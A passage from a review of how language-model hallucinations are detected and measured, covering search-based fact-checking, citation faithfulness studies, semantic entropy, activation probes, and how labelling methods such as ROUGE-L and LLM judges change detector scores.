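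Searching more did not recover the lost accuracy. An agent that chose its own searches used about nine model calls per claim instead of one. It classified 54.2% of 714 new Wikipedia claims correctly, compared with 55.7% for the single search, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These results come from one small model, and the researchers had used the 293 claims while developing the system. To see whether other models make the same mistakes, they gave ten judges identical passages from the small stores. All ten ended with "not enough information" on some claims that the annotators had found decidable, at rates from 8% to 38%. The 9-billion-parameter model had the lowest rate, so larger models were not less prone to this. However, nobody checked that all these passages were sufficient.

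### Answering from search snippets

When a chatbot searches the web, it first receives a list of results, each with a few lines of text called a snippet. It can open the pages or answer from the snippets alone. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested what difference this makes, using 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended. In one test dated 8 August 2026, they asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

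With its own web search, Luna opened no page in 54% of the cases in which it searched. The researchers then gave Luna and six configurations of open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) the same lists of results:

| | Opened no page | Cited a page it had opened |
|---|---|---|
| Answer out of date | 6.4% | 1.3% |
| Cited page contradicts the answer | 6.4% | 2.3% |

The table doesn't prove that relying on snippets causes the errors, because the models differ in other ways. The least accurate model, qwen3-8b, also most often opened nothing.

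A direct test on sports claims gives better evidence. When gemma-4-31b had to find the right page among the search results, it accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims, all without opening a page. When the page was included in its input, it accepted none. The same change reduced qwen3-8b's errors only from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49, so some models accept outdated claims even with the current page in their input.

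Opening the cited page would expose most of these mistakes. On questions that asked for a source, the cited pages contradicted 27 of the 33 outdated answers and 6 of the 694 current ones. But Luna's answer about PayPal cited an outdated article on the company's own site, which might well have reassured a reader who opened it.

### Whether a citation supports the sentence

A citation can lead to a real page that does not support the sentence it follows. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They asked ten models with web search 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, then downloaded the cited pages. They used GPT-4o-mini to compare 761,495 citing sentences with the text of the pages, and it classified 30.6% as distorting the page or having no basis in it. Partial distortions were rare, and most sentences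 had either full support or none.

The team judged separately whether each page was a suitable kind of source for the subject. A personal blog might do for a cooking question but not for a medical one. 27.1% of the citations failed this test. The criterion is crude, since it treats a specialist's blog like any other, but it identifies unsuitable sources that comparing sentences with pages would miss.

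The two failures often affected different models:

| | Sentence not faithful to the page | Unsuitable source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| Claude Haiku | 12.3% | 30.1% |

GPT-5 mostly cited reputable sources but often misreported them, while Claude Haiku reported its sources more faithfully but relied heavily on blogs. Readers would hardly notice these problems from the answers alone. When asked about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, but Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while those from Perplexity and Google cited marketing blogs.

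GPT-4o-mini's verdicts agreed well with those of human annotators, with a kappa of at least 0.79 on samples of 200. The downloaded pages are a larger source of uncertainty. The team could retrieve pages for only 63% of the citations, and forums were especially likely to block the download, so they regard their failure rates as minimums. That is plausible for unsuitable sources but less certain for unsupported sentences, because a page may have changed after the model used it, or the download may have missed part of the text. Depending on the model, 2% to 16% of citations led to pages that no longer existed or could not be reached.

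A sentence can be false even if the cited page fully supports it. *DeepResearchEval* therefore has an agent search the web for evidence about each statement in a report, cited or not, instead of relying on the report's citations.

### Claims that nobody has checked yet

When news breaks, there may be no reliable page to find. In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about false claims just before and again after it published articles on them. In the first five months, it recorded 39 major errors. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted an AI-generated picture as a real photo of the window through which a passenger had nearly been sucked out of a Ryanair flight. Grok identified a fire near Glasgow's Central Station as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv.

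After Full Fact published its articles, all the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture gave correct answers. In several other cases, the models cited Full Fact's articles. But two Gemini models still identified an AI-generated image of Earth as a photograph from the Artemis II mission after the article on it had appeared. Grok withdrew a false quotation it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then incorrectly stated that he was not the mayor.

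OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used developer access instead of the ordinary chatbots, and Google added that the Gemini models were out of date. OpenAI also pointed out that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures themselves. The 39 errors may not be typical of what users see, both for these reasons and because Full Fact chose the claims because they needed checking. Google also reported that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them. But Google tried them after Full Fact had contacted it, when articles debunking similar claims were already online, so its retest doesn't show how Gemini would have answered before anyone had published a correction.

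Chatbots had fewer problems with ordinary questions in a second project. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, researchers asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive civic topics. The most common weaknesses included giving old information as current and presenting rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

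*Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, describes some of the errors. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini correctly found that 14,526 people had arrived in small boats by 1 August, then subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July to get a total for the first half of the year. The result was wrong because it still included the arrivals on 1 August. Several chatbots correctly said on some days that England last won a major football trophy in 2025, but wrongly said 2022 on others.

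### How much search can solve

Search raised models' accuracy at judging claims by 27 to 42 percentage points in tests by Walters and colleagues, and models with search already answer the short, stable questions of SimpleQA Verified almost perfectly. Some people expect hallucinations to disappear once models look everything up.

Questions about changing facts are harder. Hu and colleagues tested 13 models on 144 such questions. Search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 48.6% to 70.1%, the best result. The questions were unusually difficult because 64 of them came from a set whose writers had revised each question until leading models failed.

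To find out why the two best models still went wrong, Hu and colleagues gave them only the pages that contained the answer, and then those pages together with the other search results. The main problem was that conflicting pages distracted a model from an answer it could find when given the right pages alone. Dixit and Pandey (2026), however, examined 250 errors by hand in *R2VC*, for a checker that uses Wikipedia, and found that most problems began with the search, which often returned evidence about the wrong person or thing. Both results are plausible because the weakest step depends on how hard the evidence is to find and how well the model reads it. Pavlíček and colleagues found that the balance between search and reading errors shifted when they changed only the store being searched.

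Models will probably misread evidence less often as they improve. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 in DeepFact-Eval, with the rest of the procedure unchanged, raised its accuracy from 83.4% to 87.2%. A better model can also write better queries, but retrieval will still fail for claims that no existing page covers.

One response is to prepare the evidence in advance. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a curated database as the most promising current approach to automated fact-checking. The list of approved websites in JSFactCheckBench is a looser version of this. A curated database would need constant updating and a way to handle conflicting evidence, and it could help with a new rumour only after someone had investigated it. The chatbots that corrected themselves about the Ryanair picture could do so because Full Fact's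 reporters had already investigated it.

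## Detecting errors without a reference: uncertainty, consistency and internal states

A detector that examines only the model does not have to wait for fact-checkers, so it could flag a false claim on the day it appears. Such detectors all assume that something measurable in the model, such as its word probabilities, the spread of its answers or its activations, differs when its answer is wrong.

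Word probabilities are the easiest signal to collect and often the weakest. *PARALLAX* (2026), a re-test of many detectors, found that word probabilities were barely better than guessing at separating hallucinated from sound answers, with an AUROC of 0.54 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and 0.51 on RAGTruth. One problem is that these probabilities also depend on wording. A model that consistently names Paris as the capital of France may still divide its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris", and so appear unsure.

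### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy avoids this problem by measuring disagreement in meaning. In the version that Farquhar and colleagues tested, it takes four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with enough randomness in its choice of words for the answers to vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. A language model, in this case GPT-3.5, makes that judgement.
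3. Estimate the probability of each meaning, by adding up the probabilities of the answers in its group or simply by taking the group's share of the ten samples.
4. Compute the entropy of these probabilities, H = −Σ p ln p.

Suppose that seven of the ten answers name one person, two name another and one names a third. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give ln 10, or 2.30, and ten identical ones would give 0. The formula doesn't take into account which answer is true, so the entropy is 0.80 whether the seven are right or the one is, and ten identical answers score 0 even if they are all wrong.

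Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six models from 2023 and five sets of questions. On average, it predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping by meaning and 0.687 for a simple probe. Counting samples worked about as well as using their probabilities, so the method can also be used with chatbots that return only text. The test scored the method on all wrong answers, including errors that a model repeats consistently, which the method is not designed to catch.

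The grouping step can count compatible answers as disagreement. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put these answers into separate groups and therefore treated the model as uncertain.

Long answers need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they mention. For each claim in a biography, a language model writes questions that the claim would answer. The original model answers each question three times, and the claim's score is the average entropy of the answers across the questions. In a small test with 150 claims about 21 people, this variant did better than asking the model whether the claim was true.

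### SelfCheckGPT and asking the model

SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence of an answer by how much newly sampled answers to the same prompt disagree with it. If a biography gives a chemist's year of birth as 1931 and the new samples give 1928, 1934 and 1940, the sentence gets a high score. The intuition, according to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), is that a model is more consistent about things it knows.

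Asking the model once whether its own sentence is false takes less computation. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025) had models write about 27,000 true sentences, turn each into a false one by changing a single fact, and then judge both. GPT-3.5 Turbo detected 21.9% of its false sentences when it answered immediately and 58.2% when it reasoned step by step first. The improvement suggests that the relevant information is often stored in the model but doesn't affect its immediate answer. Even with reasoning, it detected over 80% of the false sentences about geography and companies but under 40% of those about people and entertainment.

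The models were judging errors they had written on request, and natural errors may be harder to spot. To show that the two kinds are similar, the researchers blanked out the altered words and had a model fill the gaps. It produced the same false words 3.17% of the time, compared with 0.78% expected by chance, but about 97% of the time it wrote something else.

### How to train a probe

A probe uses the model's activations instead of the text. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) credits Azaria and Mitchell with introducing probes to hallucination detection. Their method, SAPLMA, distinguished true from false statements more accurately than output probabilities did.

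A more recent example comes from Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations:

1. The model writes long answers to thousands of prompts that ask for specific details.
2. A second model with web search, Claude 4 Sonnet, finds the names, dates and citations and labels each one as supported or not. If the search is inconclusive, the item counts as hallucinated.
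3. A program records the activations at each token, in a layer close to the model's output.
4. Training adjusts the probe until its scores match the labels as closely as possible.

The simplest probe computes a score from a weighted sum of the activations at one token: p = σ(w·h + b). Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* holds one weight for each, *b* is a constant and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training changes only *w* and *b*. A name or date gets the highest score of any of its tokens, because only some of them may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002".

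On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.87. A version that also trained small additions to the model's layers reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy adapted to long text. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports between 0.89 and 0.96 for simple probes on a smaller model. These are the best results described here for any reference-free method on long answers, and the probes add very little computation. The probe runs while the model is writing, so a system can stop an answer as soon as the probe flags a name.

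A probe needs no reference when it runs, but this one was trained on labels produced with a web search, and it inherits their errors. A human annotator agreed with the labels on 84% of 50 items. In a separate test with planted errors, the labelling procedure found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. Because the procedure counted inconclusive searches as hallucinations, the probe may also have learned to flag real but obscure names.

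Obeso and colleagues also found that a probe trained on one model can detect hallucinations in text by another. This is useful, but in that case the probe isn't picking up the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text, since the activations come from a model that is only reading it.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) makes this point about probes in general, and the experiments in *Detection Without Correction* support it. In those experiments, probes could detect errors, but altering the activations to try to correct them had no effect.

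Results also vary widely between methods. In *PARALLAX*, only SAPLMA and a newer probe called DRIFT consistently beat chance among the internal-state methods. Five others, including semantic entropy probes, scored close to 0.5.

### Recalling a fact and recalling the wrong one

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that if probes work, they mainly detect whether the model is recalling something it learned about the subject, not whether the result is true.

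Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. A model can use this association to answer correctly that his political career began there, or wrongly that he was born there. Cheang and colleagues call this kind of error an **associated hallucination**. (Their example of a correct answer, that Obama studied in Chicago, is wrong. He taught there.) If the model knows nothing about Brenda Johnston and gives her birthplace as Portland, the error is an **unassociated hallucination**, because her name contributed little to the answer.

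To separate associated from unassociated hallucinations, they asked two small models for the parents, spouse or date of birth of thousands of people. They repeated each question while blocking the connections through which later words draw on the person's name, and measured how much the probabilities of the possible answers changed. A wrong answer counts as associated if this change is larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

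These are the AUROCs for distinguishing each kind of error from correct answers by Llama:

| Signal | Unassociated | Associated |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last word of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the person's Wikipedia page | 0.87 | 0.48 |

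Page views, shown in the last row, contain no information about the model's answer, yet they identify unassociated hallucinations about as well as the answer's probability does. Both seem to indicate whether the model has learned much about the person.

Part of the gap between the columns follows from how the researchers sorted the errors. They classed errors that relied heavily on the name as associated hallucinations, which makes these resemble correct answers, and errors that relied little on it as unassociated. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this effect in their results from blocking connections. As a separate check, they altered the activations at the name and at the last word, and correct answers and associated hallucinations again responded alike. A score of 0.69 is better than guessing, so the activations carry some information about associated hallucinations, but too little to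 rely on. With the cut-off at 0.5, detection caught 60% of them and wrongly flagged 32% of the correct answers.

Training the model to decline had the same limitation. After the researchers trained Llama to refuse questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused only 28% of those that had produced associated hallucinations, which is no higher than its 29.5% refusal rate on questions it had answered correctly.

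Associated hallucinations made up only 16% of Llama's errors, but they were more common in answers about well-known people, whom users are more likely to ask about. For the least-known people, 94% of answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated. For the best-known people, 34% were unassociated and 14% were associated, so nearly three in ten errors were of the type that is hard to detect. The study covers only four simple relations and two models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the proportions may be quite different for current models.

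### When a surname suggests a birthplace

It is difficult to know how strong naturally occurring associations are, such as the one between Obama and Chicago, so Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) created their own in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birthplace, university, employer and other attributes, and trained small language models on descriptions of half of them. A number ρ set how often a person's surname determined an attribute. Surnames gave no clue to the attribute at ρ = 0, but at ρ = 0.9 they were enough to guess it correctly at least nine times in ten.

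The researchers then asked the models for the birthplaces of people from the training data and of new people, whose names differed from those only in the middle name. Detectors had to distinguish remembered answers from invented ones. Some did well when surnames did not predict birthplaces, but as ρ rose, all the methods got worse, including probes and measures based on word probabilities. The models confidently gave new people the birthplace associated with their surname.

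This experiment demonstrates the mechanism, but confidence in these answers was not unreasonable. If nine out of ten people with a surname come from one city, that city is a good guess for the next person with that surname. The answers counted as hallucinations because the people did not exist, not because the inference was poor. A detector should therefore flag them if it is meant to catch unsupported answers, but not if it is meant to catch improbable ones.

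Associations between terms can lead a model to a wrong answer. For example, one SimpleQA question asks which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but a model answered with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). On Wikipedia, "computer scientist" appears with the ACM far more often than with the academy.

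Wang and colleagues sorted SimpleQA questions by how often the terms in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. As this overlap grew, the models reported higher confidence and repeated the same answer more often. The researchers also tested probes and probability-based detectors on two open-weight models, and most did barely better than guessing on the 20% of questions with the greatest overlap. They had no access to GPT-5's activations, so they measured only its stated confidence and consistency. Questions with high overlap may also differ from the others in ways unrelated to this overlap.

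They also prove a result about a much simpler kind of model, which helps to explain the pattern. Each fact is a point on a sphere with the label +1 or −1, and the size of the model's output is its confidence. In some regions 99% of the points share a label, while in others the labels are random. A model that has memorised its training data but also generalises well gives an output near 0 for a new point in a random region, so a detector can recognise that it is guessing. For a new point in a region where one label dominates, the size of the output approaches 0.98, so a detector with any cut-off below that misses the guess. A model that only memorised would not have this problem, but it could not generalise either. The result applies to chatbots only by analogy, since the proof assumes a much simpler way of learning.

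### Errors that every sample repeats

Consistency-based detectors face a more direct difficulty when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, compared such errors with errors that vary. They drew 15 samples for each question and called an error self-consistent if all of them had the same meaning as the model's main answer. The table gives the range of AUROCs over four models and two question sets:

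| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe combined with a second model's probe | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The result for semantic entropy is true almost by definition, because when every sample agrees, the entropy is zero and no correct answer can score lower. The result for the probes is more informative, because they also do worse on self-consistent errors but remain well above chance, so the activations contain some information about these errors. However, these probes were trained on the same question set and type of error they were tested on. When trained on the other question set, they scored between 0.69 and 0.79.

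These scores are higher than the 0.69 that Cheang and colleagues obtained for associated hallucinations, but the two studies define difficult errors differently. A model can repeat a wrong answer without relying on a strong association with the subject, and an answer based on such an association can vary between samples.

Tan and colleagues tested families of models from 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Larger models gave fewer wrong answers that changed when the question was repeated, but about as many that stayed the same. If the trend continues, repeating the question will catch a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

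Different models seldom repeat the same mistake, which is why adding a second model's probe helps. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. In one test on answers by a 7-billion-parameter model, the model's own probe scored 0.825, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.874 and the combination scored 0.879. Nearly all the improvement came from the larger model, so the method relies more on a stronger model than on the original model's internal states.

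### Which errors existing methods flag

Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on TriviaQA and SimpleQA questions, using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They reported separate results for confabulations (in their sense, confident errors that no rewording corrects), semantic illusions (errors that some rewording corrects) and expressed uncertainty.

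Seven of the methods detect hallucinations by estimating uncertainty. On average these gave their highest scores to expressed uncertainty, which Kim and colleagues do not count as hallucination:

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, answer-only instructions | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Missed | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Average score, "I don't know" also invited | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
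| Missed | 50% | 36% | 31% |

A method can therefore score well overall by flagging questions that the model would have answered with "I don't know" anyway. The confabulations in the bottom row are wrong answers that the model gave even when offered the option of "I don't know". The seven methods missed 50% of them on average, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points, so some must have done much better than others.

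Kim and colleagues treat a high score on a question labeled "expressed uncertainty" as a failure of the detector, which is too harsh. A question can have that label even if the model answered its original wording with a confident falsehood, and the detectors were given only the original wording. A user would have wanted a warning about that falsehood, even though it counts as a false positive under the taxonomy.

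Activations and other internal signals detected confabulations better than the other uncertainty-based signals did. They also detected confabulations more often than they detected semantic illusions. Only four methods used internal signals, and two of those combined them with other kinds of signal, so the comparison is suggestive at most. The result may be consistent with Cheang and colleagues' finding, although the two seem to conflict. If a model that confabulates usually lacks the relevant knowledge, confabulations resemble unassociated hallucinations, which probes detect well. Detection would then be difficult when a model has learned a lot about the subject but retrieves the wrong part of it.

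### Catching some of the errors cheaply

Defenders of these methods can reply that nobody claimed they would catch every error. Farquhar and colleagues state that semantic entropy does not guarantee factual answers and does not help when a model is systematically wrong. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as one of several safeguards to reduce the risk of hallucinations in medicine, since that risk cannot be eliminated.

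Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right, 140 are errors that vary between samples and 60 are self-consistent errors. A detector flags 80% of the varying errors and 10% of everything else, and withholds the flagged answers. It withholds 198 answers, 80 of them correct. Of the remaining 802, 82 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 20% to about 10%, which is a large gain for a method that needs no search. However, self-consistent errors now make up 54 of the 82 errors, or two thirds, compared with 30% before. Asking the model again will not reveal them, and users may trust the remaining answers more because they have passed a check.

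In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) limit how often a detector rejects good answers by combining several uncertainty scores. They first record the scores for a set of questions that the model answers well. For a new question, they calculate how unusual each score would be in this set. If only 4 of 999 well-answered questions scored at least as high, the value is (1 + 4)/(1 + 999) = 0.005.

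With three scores and a limit of 10% on false positives, the method raises an alarm if the smallest value is at most 0.018, the two smallest are at most 0.036, or all three are at most 0.055, ignoring a small safety margin. The guarantee covers only false positives, and it holds with high probability if the collection is large enough and new questions resemble those in it. A confident, consistent error produces ordinary values on every score, so combining the scores does not help detect it.

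High entropy is good evidence that a model would answer differently on another attempt, and a high probe score is often good evidence that it knows little about the subject. Either is a good reason to search for evidence or decline to answer, though the answer may still be right. Low entropy or a low probe score is much weaker evidence that an answer is true, because the facts can change while the model stays the same. Suppose a model without a search tool is asked in June 2026 and again in August who the British prime minister is, and correctly names Keir Starmer in June. By August, Andy Burnham holds the office, so the same answer is false. The model's activations and the spread of its answers are the same both times, so a detector that examines only the model must give both answers the same score.

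## Automatic labels: word overlap, entailment models and LLM judges

Semantic entropy and similar detectors run without reference answers, but testing them requires some way to determine which answers were wrong, usually by comparison with a reference. People seldom label the answers by hand, because each new model produces new answers that need new labels, and the numbers are large. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 11,602 questions with two models and two prompt styles, which makes over 46,000 answers. *UHGEval* (2023), a benchmark for Chinese language models, notes that labelling on a large scale amounts to annotating a new dataset. Researchers usually have software compare each answer with the short reference answer that comes with the question, and they treat the result as the label. The software may count shared words, run an entailment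 model or prompt an LLM judge.

### Counting shared words

Researchers developed ROUGE-L to score summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that an answer and a reference text share, in the same order but not necessarily side by side. If the answer has *m* words, the reference *n* and the shared sequence *l*, the score is 2*l*/(*m* + *n*), which is the harmonic mean of the matching fractions of the answer and the reference. Answers that score below a cut-off count as hallucinated.

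Janiak and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.3. Here is what it does to three answers from their error analysis:

| Question | Reference | Answer | ROUGE-L | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When was *Pride and Prejudice* written? | 1813 | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813. | 2/13 = 0.15 | Hallucinated |
| What is one element a topographic map shows? | Relief | Elevation | 0 | Hallucinated |
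| How many episodes are in season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy*? | 24 episodes | 23 episodes | 2/4 = 0.50 | Correct |

All three labels are wrong. "Elevation" is a fair paraphrase of "relief" here, but the two have no words in common. The answer with the wrong number of episodes passes because the word "episodes" matches. The error in the top row is the most common. Against a one-word reference, any answer of six or more words scores below 0.3, even if it includes the right word.

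Researchers don't agree on the cut-off either. Valjakka and colleagues list published detector tests that used 0.3 and others that used 0.5. "The answer is Paris" scores 0.4 against "Paris", so it would count as correct with the lower cut-off and as a hallucination with the higher one. Summarisation researchers already knew about these problems. In 2022, Ji and colleagues cited evidence that leading summarisation systems, which developers evaluated with ROUGE and similar scores, hallucinated in 25% of their summaries.

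### Asking whether the reference implies the answer

An entailment model should do better than word overlap because it compares meaning. It estimates the probability that the answer follows from the reference. If the probability is below 0.5, the answer counts as hallucinated.

This works badly with short references. The single word "Melbourne" doesn't imply that the River Yarra flows through Melbourne, let alone that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria. Valjakka and colleagues ran an entailment model with 11 billion parameters on 900 answers that a person had labelled for factual correctness. The model flagged 468 of the 499 answers that the annotator had accepted. It missed just six hallucinations because it flagged almost every answer. Kappa with the human labels was between 0.03 and 0.05.

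Lowering the cut-off to 0.01 raised kappa only to between 0.22 and 0.40, even though the researchers chose that cut-off using the same answers they tested it on. The criterion therefore seems more at fault than the calibration, because entailment tests faithfulness rather than factual correctness.

### Prompting a judge

An LLM judge receives the question, the reference, the answer and instructions, and replies with a label. In the experiments by Janiak and colleagues, the judge was GPT-4o-mini and the possible labels were "correct", "incorrect" and "refuse". In one of the worked examples in the prompt, the reference is "Robert Downey Jr.", the answer is a full sentence about his playing Iron Man, and the label is "correct". That sentence would score only about 0.3 on ROUGE-L, right at the cut-off.

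Three volunteers graded 200 answers that Mistral 7B had given to real Google queries, to test whether people agree more with ROUGE-L or with the LLM judge. The volunteers agreed well with one another, with a kappa of 0.80. Both automatic labellers caught 96% of the answers the volunteers considered wrong, but only 40% of the answers ROUGE-L flagged were wrong, compared with 74% for the judge.

The gap on ordinary answers is probably smaller. The researchers picked many cases in which ROUGE-L and the judge conflicted, and in a conflict exactly one of them is right. (They can't have conflicted on every case, because both caught 96% of the errors.) So the study is good evidence that the judge is the better labeller, but poor evidence of how often either is right. On this sample, even the judge flagged one acceptable answer for roughly every three real errors.

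### The same detectors with different labels

Janiak and colleagues then scored six detectors twice, with the same answers and the same detector outputs, changing only the labels. These are the AUROCs on 3,610 Google queries, with no examples in the prompt:

| Detector | Mistral 7B, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral 7B, judge labels | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE-L labels | Llama 3.1 8B, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
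| Perplexity (how improbable the answer's words were) | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |
| Eigenscore (spread of the activations across samples) | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| eRank (variety within the activations) | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.825 | 0.632 |
| Number of words or tokens in the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.834 | 0.616 |

The paper's abstract reports a fall of up to 45.9%. This is for perplexity on Mistral's answers, where the score fell from 0.852 to 0.584, and the percentage is so high because the researchers divided the difference by the lower score. As a share of the original score, the fall is 31%. But guessing scores 0.5, so perplexity lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing, which is worse than either percentage suggests.

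The ranking of the detectors also changed with the labels. With ROUGE-L labels, answer length was the best detector for both models, and eRank came second. With the judge's labels, semantic entropy came first for both. A team that developed eRank further because of its 0.925 score would have been improving a way to find long answers.

ROUGE-L labels did not inflate every score. Semantic entropy on Llama's answers averaged 0.751 across the three question sets with ROUGE-L labels and 0.760 with the judge's. ROUGE-L distorted the results most for Mistral, apparently because the model did not follow the instruction to be brief. Mistral's accuracy on the Google queries was 7.8% according to ROUGE-L and 39.0% according to the judge. When the prompt included five examples with short answers, the estimates were closer, at 20.9% and 35.8%.

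Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations in the judge's labels for this experiment. When Llama was given examples in the prompt, 692 of its 3,610 replies to the Google queries were refusals, about 27% of all the replies labelled as hallucinated. A detector is therefore marked correct for flagging "I don't have enough information", even though this reply tells the user nothing false.

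### How far answer length will take you

The result that attracted most attention is that length remains a decent detector even with the judge's labels. Janiak and colleagues compared the detectors with three measures anyone can compute: the length of one answer, the average length of ten samples, and how much the ten lengths vary. With examples in the prompt, and averaged over the three question sets, the AUROCs were as follows:

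| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Average length of ten samples | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Average length beat every method except semantic entropy on Mistral's answers, and variation in length slightly outperformed Eigenscore on Llama's. No length measure beat semantic entropy for either model, so length can rival these methods but not replace them all. Eigenscore and eRank correlate strongly with length (between 0.76 and 0.89), which suggests that much of what they detect is length. Semantic entropy correlates less strongly with length, at 0.44 and 0.63.

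Janiak and colleagues think that wrong answers are longer because the model elaborates to stay coherent and because one error leads to another. Refusals may be part of the explanation. They count as hallucinations here, and when correct answers are only a word or two long, a polite refusal is among the longest replies. The paper doesn't report the length results without them, which would show whether refusals contribute to the difference.

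In a final experiment, they repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which added length but no information. With four repetitions, the AUROC on the Google queries rose from 0.852 to 0.964. Anyone who reports a detector's score would do well to report the score for answer length alongside it.

### Changing the judge's definition

A judge that understands paraphrase can still apply the wrong criterion. Valjakka and colleagues tested this with their 900 answers, which three small models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B) gave to 300 questions. The questions were split almost equally among TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts. The human labels were for factual correctness, and two annotators agreed on them with a kappa of 0.81.

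Seven judges labelled the same answers with different prompts. One prompt was for judging faithfulness to the reference and ruled out outside knowledge. Another was for judging factual correctness and included a warning that a claim can be missing from the reference without contradicting it. The table shows each judge's agreement with the human labels, measured by kappa, as a range over the three models that wrote the answers.

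| Judge | Faithfulness prompt | Factual-correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02–0.31 | 0.62–0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19–0.53 | 0.63–0.77 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39–0.59 | 0.60–0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69–0.74 | 0.71–0.76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.38–0.57 | 0.50–0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.21–0.38 | 0.43–0.61 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.23–0.37 | 0.22–0.47 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 acceptable answers by Mistral. The prompt told it to flag whatever the reference didn't support, so this doesn't make it a bad judge. Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have read the same instructions loosely, which happened to bring its labels closer to the human ones. On a benchmark meant to measure faithfulness, GPT-5.4 might rank above Claude Opus 4.7. Valjakka and colleagues collected no human labels for faithfulness, so their data can't show whether it would.

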